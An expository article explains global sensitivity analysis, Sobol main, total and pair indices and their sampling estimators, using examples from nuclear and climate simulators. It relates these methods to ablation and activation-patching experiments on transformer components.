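# Global sensitivity analysis and Sobol indices as a precedent for measuring interactions in neural networks

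## Simulators, ablation experiments and the difficulty of measuring interactions

Sensitivity analysis studies how the uncertainty in a model's output divides among its uncertain inputs. Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together over their full ranges, rather than changing each one slightly around a chosen value. Engineers and climate scientists use it on simulations too slow to run more than a few hundred times. Their main tool is the Sobol index, the share of the output's variance due to one input or a set of inputs.

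Researchers who study the internals of neural networks run similar experiments. They switch off parts of a network, singly or in groups, and measure how the output changes. Joint effects are hard to measure in both fields because there are so many possible groups. The question is which methods and findings from sensitivity analysis carry over to neural networks.

### Simulators and what analysts ask of them

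A simulator is a computer model that an analyst treats as a function from many uncertain inputs to an output. A run is one evaluation of the simulator with every input set to some value. In *Advanced methodology for uncertainty propagation in computer experiments*, Iooss and Marrel (2018) write the output as Y = g(X₁, …, X_d), where d is the number of inputs and g is the simulator.

Iooss and Marrel's example is CATHARE2, a code that computes how water and heat move through a nuclear reactor's cooling system during an accident. In their scenario, a pipe breaks and coolant escapes. The output is one number, the highest temperature that the cladding of the heated rods reaches. The 27 uncertain inputs are mostly coefficients for friction, heat transfer, condensation and the flow through the break. One run takes around 20 minutes on an ordinary computer, according to *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification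 of a risk measurement from a thermal-hydraulic code* (2019). Iooss and Marrel used 500 runs, which would take about a week on one machine running them in sequence.

Climate models need far more computation. The French model IPSL-CM6A-LR uses about 1,900 core-hours (one processor core working for one hour) per simulated year, according to *ArchesClimate* (2025), which compares it with a statistical imitation that needs much less computation. Ten simulated years therefore take about 19,000 core-hours. The inputs here are parameters that stand in for processes the model cannot resolve, such as the size at which cloud ice turns to snow. In *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models*, Yang, Semie and colleagues (2026) had 100 runs of the atmosphere model CAM6 in which 34 parameters varied at once. They say such collections are usually limited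 to a few hundred runs, although the number of varied parameters can also reach the hundreds. Another way to limit computation is to vary fewer parameters. *Autocalibration of the E3SM version 2 atmosphere model using a PCA-based surrogate* (2023) varied only five across 250 ten-year runs, and accepted that this left out others known to matter.

*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain a prediction is, from sensitivity analysis, which identifies the inputs responsible for that uncertainty. Analysts typically use sensitivity analysis to find the inputs that contribute most, so that they can measure those further, or the inputs that contribute so little that they can be fixed at a constant value. If the output depends strongly on an input that should be irrelevant, there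 may also be an error in the code.

All of this becomes harder when inputs interact. An interaction is the difference between the joint effect of several inputs and the sum of their separate effects. An input can seem to have no effect when varied alone and still matter a great deal in combination with others. An analyst who fixes such an input at a single value will understate the uncertainty of the prediction.

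### Changing one input at a time

The obvious experiment is to pick a starting point, usually the best guess for every input, then change one input, record the result, put the input back and go on to the next. Suppose an invented safety code has inputs A and B, each either low or high, and gives these peak temperatures:

| | B low | B high |
|---|---|---|
| **A low** | 600 °C | 630 °C |
| **A high** | 620 °C | 750 °C |

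With both inputs low, the temperature is 600 °C. Raising only A adds 20 degrees, and raising only B adds 30. An analyst who stops there expects 650 °C with both high, but the true figure is 750 °C. The missing 100 degrees is the interaction, 750 − 620 − 630 + 600, which the experiment cannot detect because it never tests both inputs high together. The measured effect of A also depends on the starting point, since lowering A when both inputs are high removes 120 degrees rather than 20.

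Changing one input at a time can miss an interaction entirely. For example, if the output is the product x₁x₂, where each input ranges from −1 to 1 and both start at zero, changing either input alone leaves the output at zero. Both inputs then seem irrelevant, although the output can take any value from −1 to 1 when they change together.

The neglected region grows quickly with the number of inputs. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* introduced a geometric argument for this, which Saltelli and colleagues repeat. If an experiment starts at the centre of a cube of side one and changes one input at a time, by up to half a unit, it never leaves the sphere that touches the cube's faces. That sphere fills about half of the cube in three dimensions, but only 0.25% in ten. Within the sphere, the experiment covers only lines through the centre, one for each input.

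One-at-a-time runs can recover the whole function, however little of the volume they cover, if the function is additive, meaning that each input contributes its own amount whatever the others do. Otherwise, how much they miss depends on how strong the interactions are, which these runs do not measure.

The practice remains popular for understandable reasons. When only one input changes, the analyst knows what caused the change in the output. Modellers also trust their starting point and prefer to stay close to it. Saltelli and colleagues add that a model is more likely to crash when many inputs change together.

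### Counting the possible terms

A function of two inputs, A and B, can have a term for A, a term for B and a term for the pair. In general, every non-empty subset of the inputs can have its own term, so a function of d inputs can have up to 2^d − 1 terms. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) notes the same growth in the number of corresponding indices. Ten inputs give up to 1,023 terms. The 27 inputs of the CATHARE2 study give up to 134,217,727, and the study used 500 runs.

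Most analysts therefore estimate only low-order terms, where a term's order is the number of inputs it involves jointly. Practitioners rarely go above order two, according to *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012), because of the computing time and because higher-order terms are hard to interpret. For CATHARE2, that still leaves 27 single terms and 351 pairs. Stopping at pairs is safe only if the remaining 134 million terms are small in total. The single and pair terms alone cannot show this, so the analyst also needs a quantity that combines many terms into one number.

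The mathematics behind these terms is older than the simulators. *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* (2012) traces it to the analysis of variance of Fisher and Mackenzie in 1923, which split the variance of a quantity among all subsets of the factors in an experiment with finitely many settings. Hoeffding extended the decomposition to functions of continuous inputs in 1948, in *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, a paper on U-statistics, which are estimates that average a function over selections from a sample. The Soviet mathematician Ilya Sobol' arrived at the same decomposition in 1969 while working on numerical integration. In *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (1990), he proved a decomposition theorem and proposed a random-sampling algorithm for estimating how sensitive a function is to any group of its variables.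 That paper was in Russian, and an English version followed in 1993. In 1996 Homma and Saltelli added the total-effect index, which sums every term that involves a given input.

### Taking a neural network apart

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most language models. It receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. A higher logit means a higher probability.

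*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the inside of a transformer in a way that suits experiments. Each token starts as a vector, and each layer in turn computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back in. The residual stream is the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one token's position to another's. An MLP layer works on each position separately, through a large number of simple units called neurons.

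A component is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on, such as a head, a neuron or a whole layer. Ablation removes a component's contribution during a run, and the researcher must choose what to put in its place.

- Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. It is the easiest to carry out, but zero has no special meaning inside a network, and the result can be a state unlike anything the network produces in normal use.
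- Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over some set of prompts.
- Resample ablation, or a swap, puts in the output that the same component had on another prompt. Many papers call this activation patching.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explain that mean and resample ablation both remove the information that varies across the chosen prompts and keep the information that is constant. Their running example is a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the correct next word is "Mary". If the replacement comes from a sentence of the same form with three different names, the ablated head loses its information about who did what but keeps whatever it carried about the grammar. According to *The Hydra Effect* (2023), however, mean ablation inserts an average activation,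 whereas resampling averages the effects of many different insertions. The two methods can therefore give different results in a nonlinear network.

The replacement value corresponds to the "low" setting in the temperature table, so changing it changes the experiment. Miller and colleagues compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were identical. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a paper on a vision network, names the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution as choices that researchers often leave implicit.

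Measuring interactions requires particular care in choosing the metric. A common choice is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which cancels anything that raises both logits equally. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer it to probability because a component can easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference, while the same contribution can shift a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the baseline. For example, suppose only two answers are possible, both start at 50%, and two components each add 2 to the logit difference. Either component alone raises the probability of the right answer to 88%, a gain of 38 points. Adding the two gains would predict 126%, but the components together raise the probability to 98%. They therefore seem to interact strongly on the probability scale,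 even though they do not interact at all on the logit scale.

### Redundant components

According to Heimersheim and Nanda, researchers exploring a network typically patch one component at a time across the whole model. This is the experiment from the temperature table with the intact network as the starting point, and it goes wrong in the same way.

Suppose a behaviour needs either component A or component B. Ablating one of them changes nothing, because the other still works, so a sweep of single ablations misses both. If both components instead carry activations from a different prompt, restoring either one brings the behaviour back, so each looks sufficient. If the behaviour needs A and B together, single ablations identify both components, but single restorations identify neither.

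Trained networks contain a weaker version of the either-or case. In the language model GPT-2, some attention heads copy the right name into the answer. When researchers ablate one, backup heads that had contributed little partly compensate for it. Heimersheim and Nanda, citing *The Hydra Effect*, put this compensation at about 70% of the original contribution, so a single ablation shows only about 30%. They add that an effect of this size is usually still visible. One-at-a-time ablation would therefore usually find such a head but underestimate its contribution.

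### The common form

Let zᵢ = 1 if component i is kept and zᵢ = 0 if it is ablated. The list of settings is called a mask, and the logit difference is a function f(z₁, …, z_d) that a researcher can observe for one mask per run. This function has the same form as Y = g(X₁, …, X_d), but its inputs are the components' settings, and the prompt is one of the fixed conditions of the experiment. GPT-2 small, which many of these studies use, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

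| | CATHARE2 | CAM6 | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 27 physical coefficients | 34 parameters | 144 attention heads |
| Setting of an input | a value from a probability distribution | a value from a plausible range | kept or ablated |
| Output | peak cladding temperature | climate averages | logit difference |
| Pairs | 351 | 561 | 10,296 |
| Non-empty subsets | about 1.3 × 10⁸ | about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ | about 2.2 × 10⁴³ |

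Running a small network takes much less compute than running a climate model. Compute is still a constraint because there are more components, a stable result requires averaging over many prompts, and large models are slow enough that researchers resort to fast approximations of patching.

Some results from sensitivity analysis apply directly to networks because they are theorems about any function of independent inputs. Claims about which terms tend to be large may not carry over, because they describe particular simulators. The structure of a transformer gives reasons to expect either separate effects or strong interactions. Heads add their outputs to a shared sum, which favours separate effects. But every later layer computes a nonlinear function of that sum, so ablating an early head also changes what later layers contribute.

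## Dividing output variance into main effects and interactions

In the temperature table, raising input A added 20 degrees from one starting point and 120 from another. The functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) removes this dependence on a starting point by averaging over all settings of the other inputs. It then splits the function into a constant, one-input terms, two-input terms and so on.

The analyst must first give each input a probability distribution. The inputs must also be independent, meaning that the value of one carries no information about the value of another.

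### Building the decomposition

The terms come from repeated averaging and subtraction. E[Y | X_i] is the average output when X_i is fixed and all other inputs vary.

1. The constant is the average output: f₀ = E[Y].
2. The term for one input is the average output at each value of that input, minus the constant: f_i = E[Y | X_i] − f₀.
3. The term for a pair is the average output at each combination of the two values, minus everything already assigned: f_ij = E[Y | X_i, X_j] − f_i − f_j − f₀.
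4. Larger sets follow the same rule. The term for a set is its conditional average minus the terms of all its smaller subsets.

The last term, for all the inputs together, is whatever remains, so the terms always add up to the original function. In the temperature table, suppose A and B are each equally likely to be low or high. The average output is 650 °C. It is 615 °C when A is low and 685 °C when A is high, so f_A is −35 or +35. The same calculation gives −40 or +40 for f_B.

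| A, B | Output | f₀ | f_A | f_B | f_AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | 600 | 650 | −35 | −40 | +25 |
| low, high | 630 | 650 | −35 | +40 | −25 |
| high, low | 620 | 650 | +35 | −40 | −25 |
| high, high | 750 | 650 | +35 | +40 | +25 |

The interaction of 100 degrees is still there, but the ANOVA spreads it over the four settings as plus or minus 25.

Each term averages to zero over any one of its own inputs. In the last column, for example, the two values with A low cancel. It follows that the terms are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different terms averages to zero. One of the two terms must contain an input that the other lacks, and averaging over that input first makes the product vanish. When the analyst squares Y − f₀ and takes the average, all the cross-products therefore drop out and only the variances of the terms remain:

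Var(Y) = Σ V_i + Σ V_ij + … + V_12…d

Here V_i is the variance of f_i, V_ij is the variance of f_ij, and so on. In the temperature table, the total of 3,450 is 35² + 40² + 25², or 1,225 + 1,600 + 625.

The theorem requires independent inputs and an output with finite variance, but the function need not be smooth. The inputs need not be continuous either, as Hoyt and Owen (2020) note in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, so a switch with two positions is a valid input.

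### The indices

Dividing these variances, or sums of them, by Var(Y) gives the Sobol indices.

- **The main-effect index** is S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y), the share due to input i acting alone.
- **The pair index** is S_ij = Var(E[Y | X_i, X_j]) / Var(Y) − S_i − S_j, the share due to the interaction of i and j, without their main effects.
- **The closed index of a group u** is Var(E[Y | X_u]) / Var(Y). It adds up the shares of all terms whose inputs all belong to the group. For a pair, it equals S_i + S_j + S_ij.
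- **The total-effect index** is T_i = E[Var(Y | X_−i)] / Var(Y), where X_−i means every input except i. It adds up the shares of all terms that involve i, alone or with others. The total index of a group likewise counts every term that involves at least one member, and equals one minus the closed index of the remaining inputs.

Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021) describe in *sensobol* how to see a main effect in a scatterplot. The analyst plots the output of many runs against X_i, divides the horizontal axis into narrow bins and calculates the mean output in each bin. The variance of those means is approximately V_i.

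S_i is also the fraction of the output variance that would disappear, on average, if an analyst learned the true value of X_i. T_i is the fraction that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew every input except X_i. Puy and colleagues therefore use S_i to decide which input to study further and T_i to decide which inputs to hold constant.

Papers use different notation for pairs of inputs. *sensobol* subtracts the main effects in its formula for S_ij, but its text describes the result as including them. *Adaptive use of replicated Latin Hypercube Designs for computing Sobol' sensitivity indices* (2021) uses S for the closed index, which includes the main effects, and an underlined S for the interaction alone. A reader who takes the closed index for the interaction will mistake a pair of strong main effects for a strong interaction.

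The shares of all the terms add up to one, and none is negative because each is a variance. The S_i are only some of these shares, so they add up to at most one, and to exactly one only when the function is additive. The T_i add up to at least one because they count each interaction once for every input it involves. In the temperature table, S is 0.355 for A and 0.464 for B, and the share of their interaction is 0.181, so the S_i add up to 0.82 and the T_i to 1.18. The sum of the T_i is also called the mean dimension, because it is the average number of inputs in a term, weighted by the terms' shares.

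### The Ishigami function

Papers on sensitivity analysis often test their methods on the Ishigami function, whose indices have exact values:

Y = sin(x₁) + 7 sin²(x₂) + 0.1 x₃⁴ sin(x₁)

The three inputs are independent and uniform between −π and π.

Over this range, sin(x₁) averages to zero, which removes the first and third parts. The average of sin²(x₂) is one half, so the constant f₀ is 3.5.

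The average of x₃⁴ is π⁴/5, or about 19.48. With x₁ fixed, the first and third parts average to (1 + π⁴/50) sin(x₁), so f₁, the term for x₁, is about 2.948 sin(x₁). Its variance is 2.948²/2, or about 4.346.

**The term for x₂.** Subtracting the constant leaves f₂ = 7 sin²(x₂) − 3.5, which equals −3.5 cos(2x₂). Its variance is 3.5²/2, or 6.125.

The input x₃ appears in only one part of the function, and averaging over x₁ removes that part. The average output is 3.5 at every value of x₃, so f₃, the term for x₃, is zero.

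The interaction between x₁ and x₃ is f₁₃ = 0.1 (x₃⁴ − π⁴/5) sin(x₁), the remainder of the third part after subtracting f₁. The variance of x₃⁴ is π⁸/9 − π⁸/25, or about 674.7, so the variance of f₁₃ is 0.01 × 674.7 × ½, or 3.374.

x₂ appears only in its own term, so it doesn't interact with the other inputs. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Stochastic Computer Models with joint metamodels* (2008) gives the average output for known x₁ and x₂ as (1 + π⁴/50) sin(x₁) + 7 sin²(x₂), which is a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂.

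Dividing each variance component by the total variance, 13.845, gives 0.244 for the x₁–x₃ pair and the following indices, which match the closed-form expressions in *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels* (2019).

| Input | S_i | T_i | T_i − S_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.314 | 0.558 | 0.244 |
| x₂ | 0.442 | 0.442 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0.244 | 0.244 |

The two indices rank different inputs first. An analyst who can measure only one input should choose x₂, because measuring it would remove 44% of the variance on average, compared with 31% for x₁. But x₁ contributes to more of the variance (56%) because it also interacts with x₃.

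The total indices of individual inputs do not generally sum to the total index of the group. The total index for x₁ and x₃ as a group is 0.558, the same as for x₁ alone, but their separate total indices sum to 0.80 because that sum counts their interaction twice.

### When an analyst can fix an input

An input with S_i = 0 can still affect the output. S_i is zero whenever the average output is the same at every value of the input, even if the spread of the output changes. In the Ishigami function, S₃ = 0, but the output has a variance of 6.6 when x₃ is 0 and 63.8 when x₃ is π. An analyst who fixed x₃ at zero because S₃ = 0 would report a variance of 6.6 instead of the full 13.8.

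If an input's total effect T_i is zero, every term involving that input has zero variance. The output therefore does not depend on the input, and the analyst can fix it anywhere in its range. For this reason, Plischke and Borgonovo (2013), in *What about totals?*, call the total effect both necessary and sufficient for deciding whether an output depends on an input.

T_i is often small but not zero. *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) proves bounds on the error caused by fixing an input, measured as the mean squared difference between the original output and the output with the input fixed, divided by the output variance. The error is at least T_i, whichever value the analyst picks. If the analyst picks the value at random from the input's distribution, the error averages 2T_i and has at least an even chance of being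 below 3T_i. With T_i = 0.01, the error is then below 3% at least half the time and below 11% at least nine times in ten. Fixing x₃ at zero in the Ishigami function gives an error of 38%, and no value gives less than 24%.

These conclusions hold only for the input distributions used in the analysis. In *A New Uncertainty Importance Measure* (first published in 2007), Borgonovo (2012) computed indices for a formula from nuclear risk assessment that gives the probability of a system failure as the sum of ten products, each of three inputs. With moderately uncertain inputs, the S_i added up to 0.94, leaving 6% of the variance to interactions. Borgonovo then kept the formula the same but widened every input distribution, raising the ratio of its 95th percentile to its median from 2 to 6. The sum of the S_i fell to 0.57, and the share due to interactions rose to 43%.

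### What the gap between T_i and S_i leaves out

The gap T_i − S_i is the share of output variance due to all interactions that involve input i. It is useful because an analyst can obtain it without estimating each interaction separately. But it does not show which inputs interact with i, how many interact at once, or whether they strengthen or weaken each other's effects.

In the Ishigami function, only x₁ and x₃ have a gap, so they must interact with each other. With more inputs, it is harder to tell which ones interact. Sobol′ gives an example with eight inputs, where the output is a product of eight factors and the first two vary much more than the rest. The gap for x₁ is about 0.168, which is the sum of 127 interaction terms. This total does not show that the pair x₁ and x₂ alone accounts for 0.110, while x₁ paired with each of the other six inputs accounts for only 0.007.

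The order of the interactions can be just as unclear. Suppose that four inputs each have a gap of 0.1. Input 1 might interact with 2 and input 3 with 4, or 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, or all four might share a single four-way term. The sum of the S_i distinguishes the four-way term from the pairs, because interactions account for 0.1 of the variance with the four-way term and 0.2 with the pairs. It does not show which inputs form the pairs.

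The sign of an interaction is missing even from the pair index, because a variance is an average of squares. Consider a second safety code beside the first:

| A, B | First code | Second code |
|---|---|---|
| low, low | 600 | 550 |
| low, high | 630 | 680 |
| high, low | 620 | 670 |
| high, high | 750 | 700 |

Raising both inputs adds 150 degrees in either code. In the first, most of that rise requires both inputs. In the second, raising A alone adds 120 degrees and raising B alone adds 130, so either input produces most of the rise by itself. The interaction is +100 degrees in the first code and −100 in the second, yet every Sobol index is the same for both codes. Omitting the sign is a serious limitation for neural networks, because the first pattern resembles two components that a behaviour needs together, and the second resembles two components that can replace each other.

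*A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria* (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2016) proves a general version of this for models that score an option on several criteria. In the multilinear model, which extends a function of on-off inputs to values in between, the variance of each term is proportional to the square of a signed coefficient called the Banzhaf interaction. For a pair of inputs, this coefficient is the four-corner difference averaged over the settings of the other inputs. It is +100 in one of the two codes and −100 in the other. Squaring removes the sign, so an analyst who needs it must estimate the coefficient or the term f_ij.

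### Variance as a summary of uncertainty

All these indices measure uncertainty by variance. Variance averages squared distances from the mean, so a few extreme outputs can dominate it. Distributions of very different shapes can also have the same variance. Borgonovo argues that variance is enough to describe a decision-maker's uncertainty only in special cases, such as when the output is normally distributed.

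*Comparison of global sensitivity analysis methods for a fire spread model* (2024) reports a case where the choice of sensitivity measure changes which input ranks first. In one region of the inputs, the output has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are relatively common. The Sobol index for wind speed in that region is more than 50% higher than the one for relative humidity. Two measures that use the whole output distribution rank humidity first, and a third ranks wind speed first by a smaller margin. Wind speed has the higher Sobol index because fixing it removes the tail, and much of the variance with it. This is a fault only if the tail matters little to the analyst. Someone preparing for the fastest fires might have good reason to rank wind speed first.

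Moment-independent measures compare whole distributions instead of their variances. *gsaot* (2025), which describes a software package for such measures, sets out the common scheme. The analyst takes the distribution of the output, compares it with the distribution after X_i becomes known, and averages the distance between the two over the possible values of X_i. If the distance is the squared difference between the two means, the result is V_i, the numerator of S_i. Borgonovo uses the area between the two density curves:

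δ_i = ½ E[ ∫ | p_Y(y) − p_Y|Xi(y) | dy ]

p_Y is the density of the output, and p_Y|Xi is its density once X_i is known. δ runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 when the output is independent of the input. It also detects inputs that change only the output's spread. For the Ishigami function, Plischke and Borgonovo estimated δ at 0.25, 0.43 and 0.21 for the three inputs, so x₃ is not negligible. Transforming the output by an increasing function, such as a logarithm, leaves δ unchanged but can change every Sobol index. Converting the logit difference to a probability in the earlier two-answer example is such a transformation.

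The choice of measure mostly affects which inputs rank highest. Borgonovo also tested the Ishigami function with 5 in place of 7, which weakens x₂. x₁ then ranked first by variance, with a main effect of 0.39 against 0.29 for x₂, but x₂ ranked first by δ, at 0.39 against 0.33. *Derivative based global sensitivity analysis and its entropic link* (Yang, 2023) discusses the ratio x₁/x₂ of two skewed inputs. Their total-effect indices are equal, but measures based on the whole distribution rank x₁ higher. *Measuring Uncertainty Importance* (Borgonovo, 2006) found that the two families of measures agreed on which inputs had little influence, so the choice matters less to an analyst who only wants to fix unimportant inputs at constant values.

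Other measures target particular features of the output. *Quantile based global sensitivity measures* (2016) proposes indices for analysts interested in extreme values. In its creep-fatigue example, where the output distribution is symmetric, these indices rank the inputs in the same order as the Sobol indices and δ. *The Uncertain Policy Price of Scaling Direct Air Capture* (2026) uses an index based on optimal transport, which measures the least movement of probability mass needed to turn one distribution into another. The index separates an input's influence on the mean of the outputs, on their variances and covariances, and on the rest of their distribution.

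Most of these alternatives have a serious weakness for studying interactions. Da Veiga (2021), in *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects*, points out that they generally lack an equivalent of the ANOVA. Without one, subtracting two single-input values from the value for the pair does not necessarily isolate the interaction. In Borgonovo's version of the Ishigami function, for example, the three values of δ add up to 1.00 and Borgonovo calls the effects of the inputs separable, but the interaction between x₁ and x₃ accounts for 31% of the variance.

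Da Veiga proves that two families of distribution-based measures divide into main effects and interactions that add up to a fixed total. Both families use a kernel, a function that scores how similar two outputs are. With a suitable kernel, the measures respond to any change in the output distribution. If the kernel is the product of the two outputs, one of the families reproduces the Sobol indices.

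## Sampling designs for main and total effects

The indices of the Ishigami function came from integrals that can be solved by hand. This isn't possible for a simulator, so an analyst has to estimate S_i and T_i from runs. Estimating them directly from their definitions would take a very large number of runs. For example, the numerator of S_i is the variance of E[Y | X_i]. To estimate it directly, the analyst would fix X_i at one value, average many runs in which all the other inputs vary, and repeat this for many other values of X_i. With 1,000 values and 1,000 runs at each, this takes a million runs for one input and 50 million for 50 inputs.

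The analyst can avoid this nested averaging by comparing pairs of runs that share some input values, without estimating ANOVA terms such as f_i or f_ij.

### The pick-freeze design

In a pick-freeze design, each comparison freezes some inputs and picks new values for the others. Puy and colleagues describe the standard layout in *sensobol*:

1. Draw N random settings of all d inputs and write them as the rows of a matrix **A**. Draw another N settings independently and write them as the rows of a matrix **B**. (These matrices have nothing to do with inputs A and B in the temperature table.)
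2. For each input i, copy **A** and replace its i-th column with the i-th column of **B**. This gives a hybrid matrix, **H**_i.
3. Run the simulator on every row of **A**, **B** and the d hybrids, which takes N(d + 2) runs.

Each row of **H**_i differs from the same row of **A** only in input i, so comparing the model's outputs on **H**_i and **A** gives T_i. Each row of **H**_i shares only input i with the same row of **B**, so comparing the outputs on **H**_i and **B** gives S_i.

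The usual formula for the total effect is Jansen's. Here f(A), f(B) and f(H_i) are the outputs from one row of each matrix, and "mean" is the average over the N rows:

T_i ≈ ½ mean[(f(A) − f(H_i))²] / Var(Y)

The numerator of T_i is half the mean squared change in the output when input i is redrawn. When every input except i is held fixed, f(A) and f(H_i) are two independent draws from the same distribution, with variance Var(Y | X_−i). Their difference has mean zero and twice that variance, so half its mean square is Var(Y | X_−i). Averaging over the other inputs gives E[Var(Y | X_−i)], which is the numerator.

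For the main effect, the usual choice is Saltelli's formula:

S_i ≈ mean[f(B) (f(H_i) − f(A))] / Var(Y)

Given the shared value of X_i, f(B) and f(H_i) are independent, and both have mean E[Y | X_i]. Their product therefore averages to the mean square of E[Y | X_i], which is V_i + f₀². The rows of **A** and **B** are independent, so f(B) f(A) averages to f₀², and subtracting this from the first average gives V_i.

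One row of each matrix for the Ishigami function shows the calculation. The last two columns contain the row's contributions to the numerators of T_i and S_i.

| Matrix | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Output | ½ (f(A) − f(H_i))² | f(B) (f(H_i) − f(A)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.797 | | |
| **B** | −0.5 | 2.0 | −3.0 | 1.425 | | |
| **H**₁ | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.362 | 5.9 | −4.9 |
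| **H**₂ | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7.976 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| **H**₃ | 1.0 | 0.5 | −3.0 | 9.266 | 15.0 | 7.8 |

Over many rows, the contributions to T_i average 7.7, 6.1 and 3.4, and those to S_i average 4.3, 6.1 and 0. A single row's contributions can be far from these averages. Jansen's estimate of T_i cannot be negative because it sums squares. The products used to estimate S_i can have either sign, so estimates of a small S_i often fall below zero.

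### What the runs cost

Each extra input adds one hybrid matrix, or N runs. With 50 inputs and N = 1,000, estimating all the main and total effects takes 1,000 × (50 + 2) = 52,000 runs. At CATHARE2's 20 minutes per run, that would take almost two years on one machine.

Some designs use more than two independent matrices. Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2020) compared estimators of the total effect in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* and found that two matrices worked better. They also improved the estimates by giving more runs to the most important inputs.

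Estimating pair indices can take many more model runs. The obvious method builds another hybrid matrix for each pair by exchanging two columns. Fifty inputs form 1,225 pairs, so at 1,000 runs per matrix this adds 1,225,000 runs.

A method that needs fewer runs adds only a second set of hybrids, **H′**_j, which are copies of **B** with column j taken from **A**. **H**_i and **H′**_j share exactly two inputs, i (from **B**) and j (from **A**). The covariance of their outputs is therefore the closed variance of the pair, and subtracting V_i and V_j leaves the interaction. Estimating all 1,225 pairs this way takes only 50,000 extra runs, for a total of 2N(d + 1) = 102,000.

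The estimates may still be too noisy to be useful. Two columns of N independent random numbers have a chance correlation of about 1/√N, or 0.03 for N = 1,000, and covariance-based estimates have errors of about this size. If the 1,225 pairs shared the whole output variance equally, each would have an index of 0.0008, well below the error. A design of this size can therefore find a few strong pairs but not measure many weak ones.

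With few inputs, an analyst can use a much larger N. Puy and colleagues analysed a three-input model of population growth with N = 8,192 and separate hybrids for the pairs, which took 114,688 runs. The main effects added up to only 0.26. The interaction between the growth rate and the initial population had an index of 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 0.72. The estimates for the other two pairs were −0.004 and 0.012, and both intervals included zero.

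### Small main effects

Saltelli's formula multiplies the difference f(H_i) − f(A) by f(B) without first subtracting the mean output. Adding 100 to every output does not change the true indices, but it adds 100 times the sample average of that difference to the numerator. This average tends to zero as N grows but is only close to zero in a finite sample. When the mean output is large compared with its spread, the resulting error can be larger than a small index.

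*Better estimation of small Sobol' sensitivity indices* (Owen, 2012) studies a product of three factors with a mean of 27 and a variance of only about 1.4. Its smallest main-effect index is 0.048. Sobol′ and Myshetskaya had earlier estimated the numerator of this index with Sobol′'s original formula, which subtracts the squared mean at the end. After 256,000 samples, their estimate was still more than twice the true value.

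The simplest remedy is to subtract the mean from the multiplying output first. *Different numerical estimators for main effect global sensitivity indices* (2016) lists this version under Owen's name for it, "Oracle", so called because the true mean is unknown in practice and the analyst has to estimate it. In Owen's test, using the exact mean made the estimate of the smallest index 518 times as efficient as the one from Saltelli's formula, where efficiency is the inverse of the variance, adjusted for the number of runs.

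Owen proposed multiplying two changes in the output instead. Each is the change when input i is redrawn and the other inputs are held fixed, at independent random settings for the two changes. If input i hardly matters, both changes are small, and so is the noise in their product. Each sample takes four runs rather than three, but the estimate of the smallest index was 4,256 times as efficient as Saltelli's.

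These gains depend on the function and on the size of the index. In the same test, subtracting the exact mean from both outputs worked about five times as well as Owen's formula for the largest single-input index, 0.76. On a six-input product with a mean of 1, Owen's formula was about 5.5 times as efficient as Saltelli's for indices of 0.01, but less efficient for indices of 0.165.

Azzini, Mara and Rosati (2020), in *Monte Carlo estimators of first- and total-orders Sobol' indices*, point out another problem. In theory S_i can never exceed T_i, but the Saltelli and Jansen estimates can break this rule. Their alternative runs both sets of hybrids, at a cost of 2N(d + 1), and uses

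S_i ≈ ½ mean[(f(A) − f(H_i)) (f(H′_i) − f(B))] / Var(Y)

Both brackets contain the effect of the same change in input i, one with the other inputs set as in **A** and one with them set as in **B**. The matching estimate of T_i replaces the product of these two effects with the average of their squares. A product of two numbers is never larger than the average of their squares, so the estimate of S_i never exceeds that of T_i. If input i has no interactions, the two effects are equal in every row, and the estimates agree exactly however many rows there are.

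Azzini and colleagues tested both methods 100 times on the Ishigami function with about 500 runs each. The symmetric formula gave equal main and total effects for x₂ every time, as it should. The standard pair sometimes gave x₂ a main effect larger than its total effect. For an analyst looking for interactions, this matters more than the error in either index alone, because T_i − S_i measures the interactions involving x_i.

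### Reusing runs

Jansen's formula needs only pairs of runs that differ in one input. Hoyt and Owen compare three ways to collect N such pairs for each input:

| Design | How it forms the pairs | Runs | With d = 50, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | two fresh runs for every pair | 2Nd | 100,000 |
| Radial | one baseline, compared with d runs that each change one input | N(d + 1) | 51,000 |
| Winding stairs | changes one input after another and keeps each new value | Nd + 1 | 50,001 |

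The radial design is the pick-freeze design without the runs on **B**. In winding stairs, each run is the baseline for the next, and after d steps every input has a new value.

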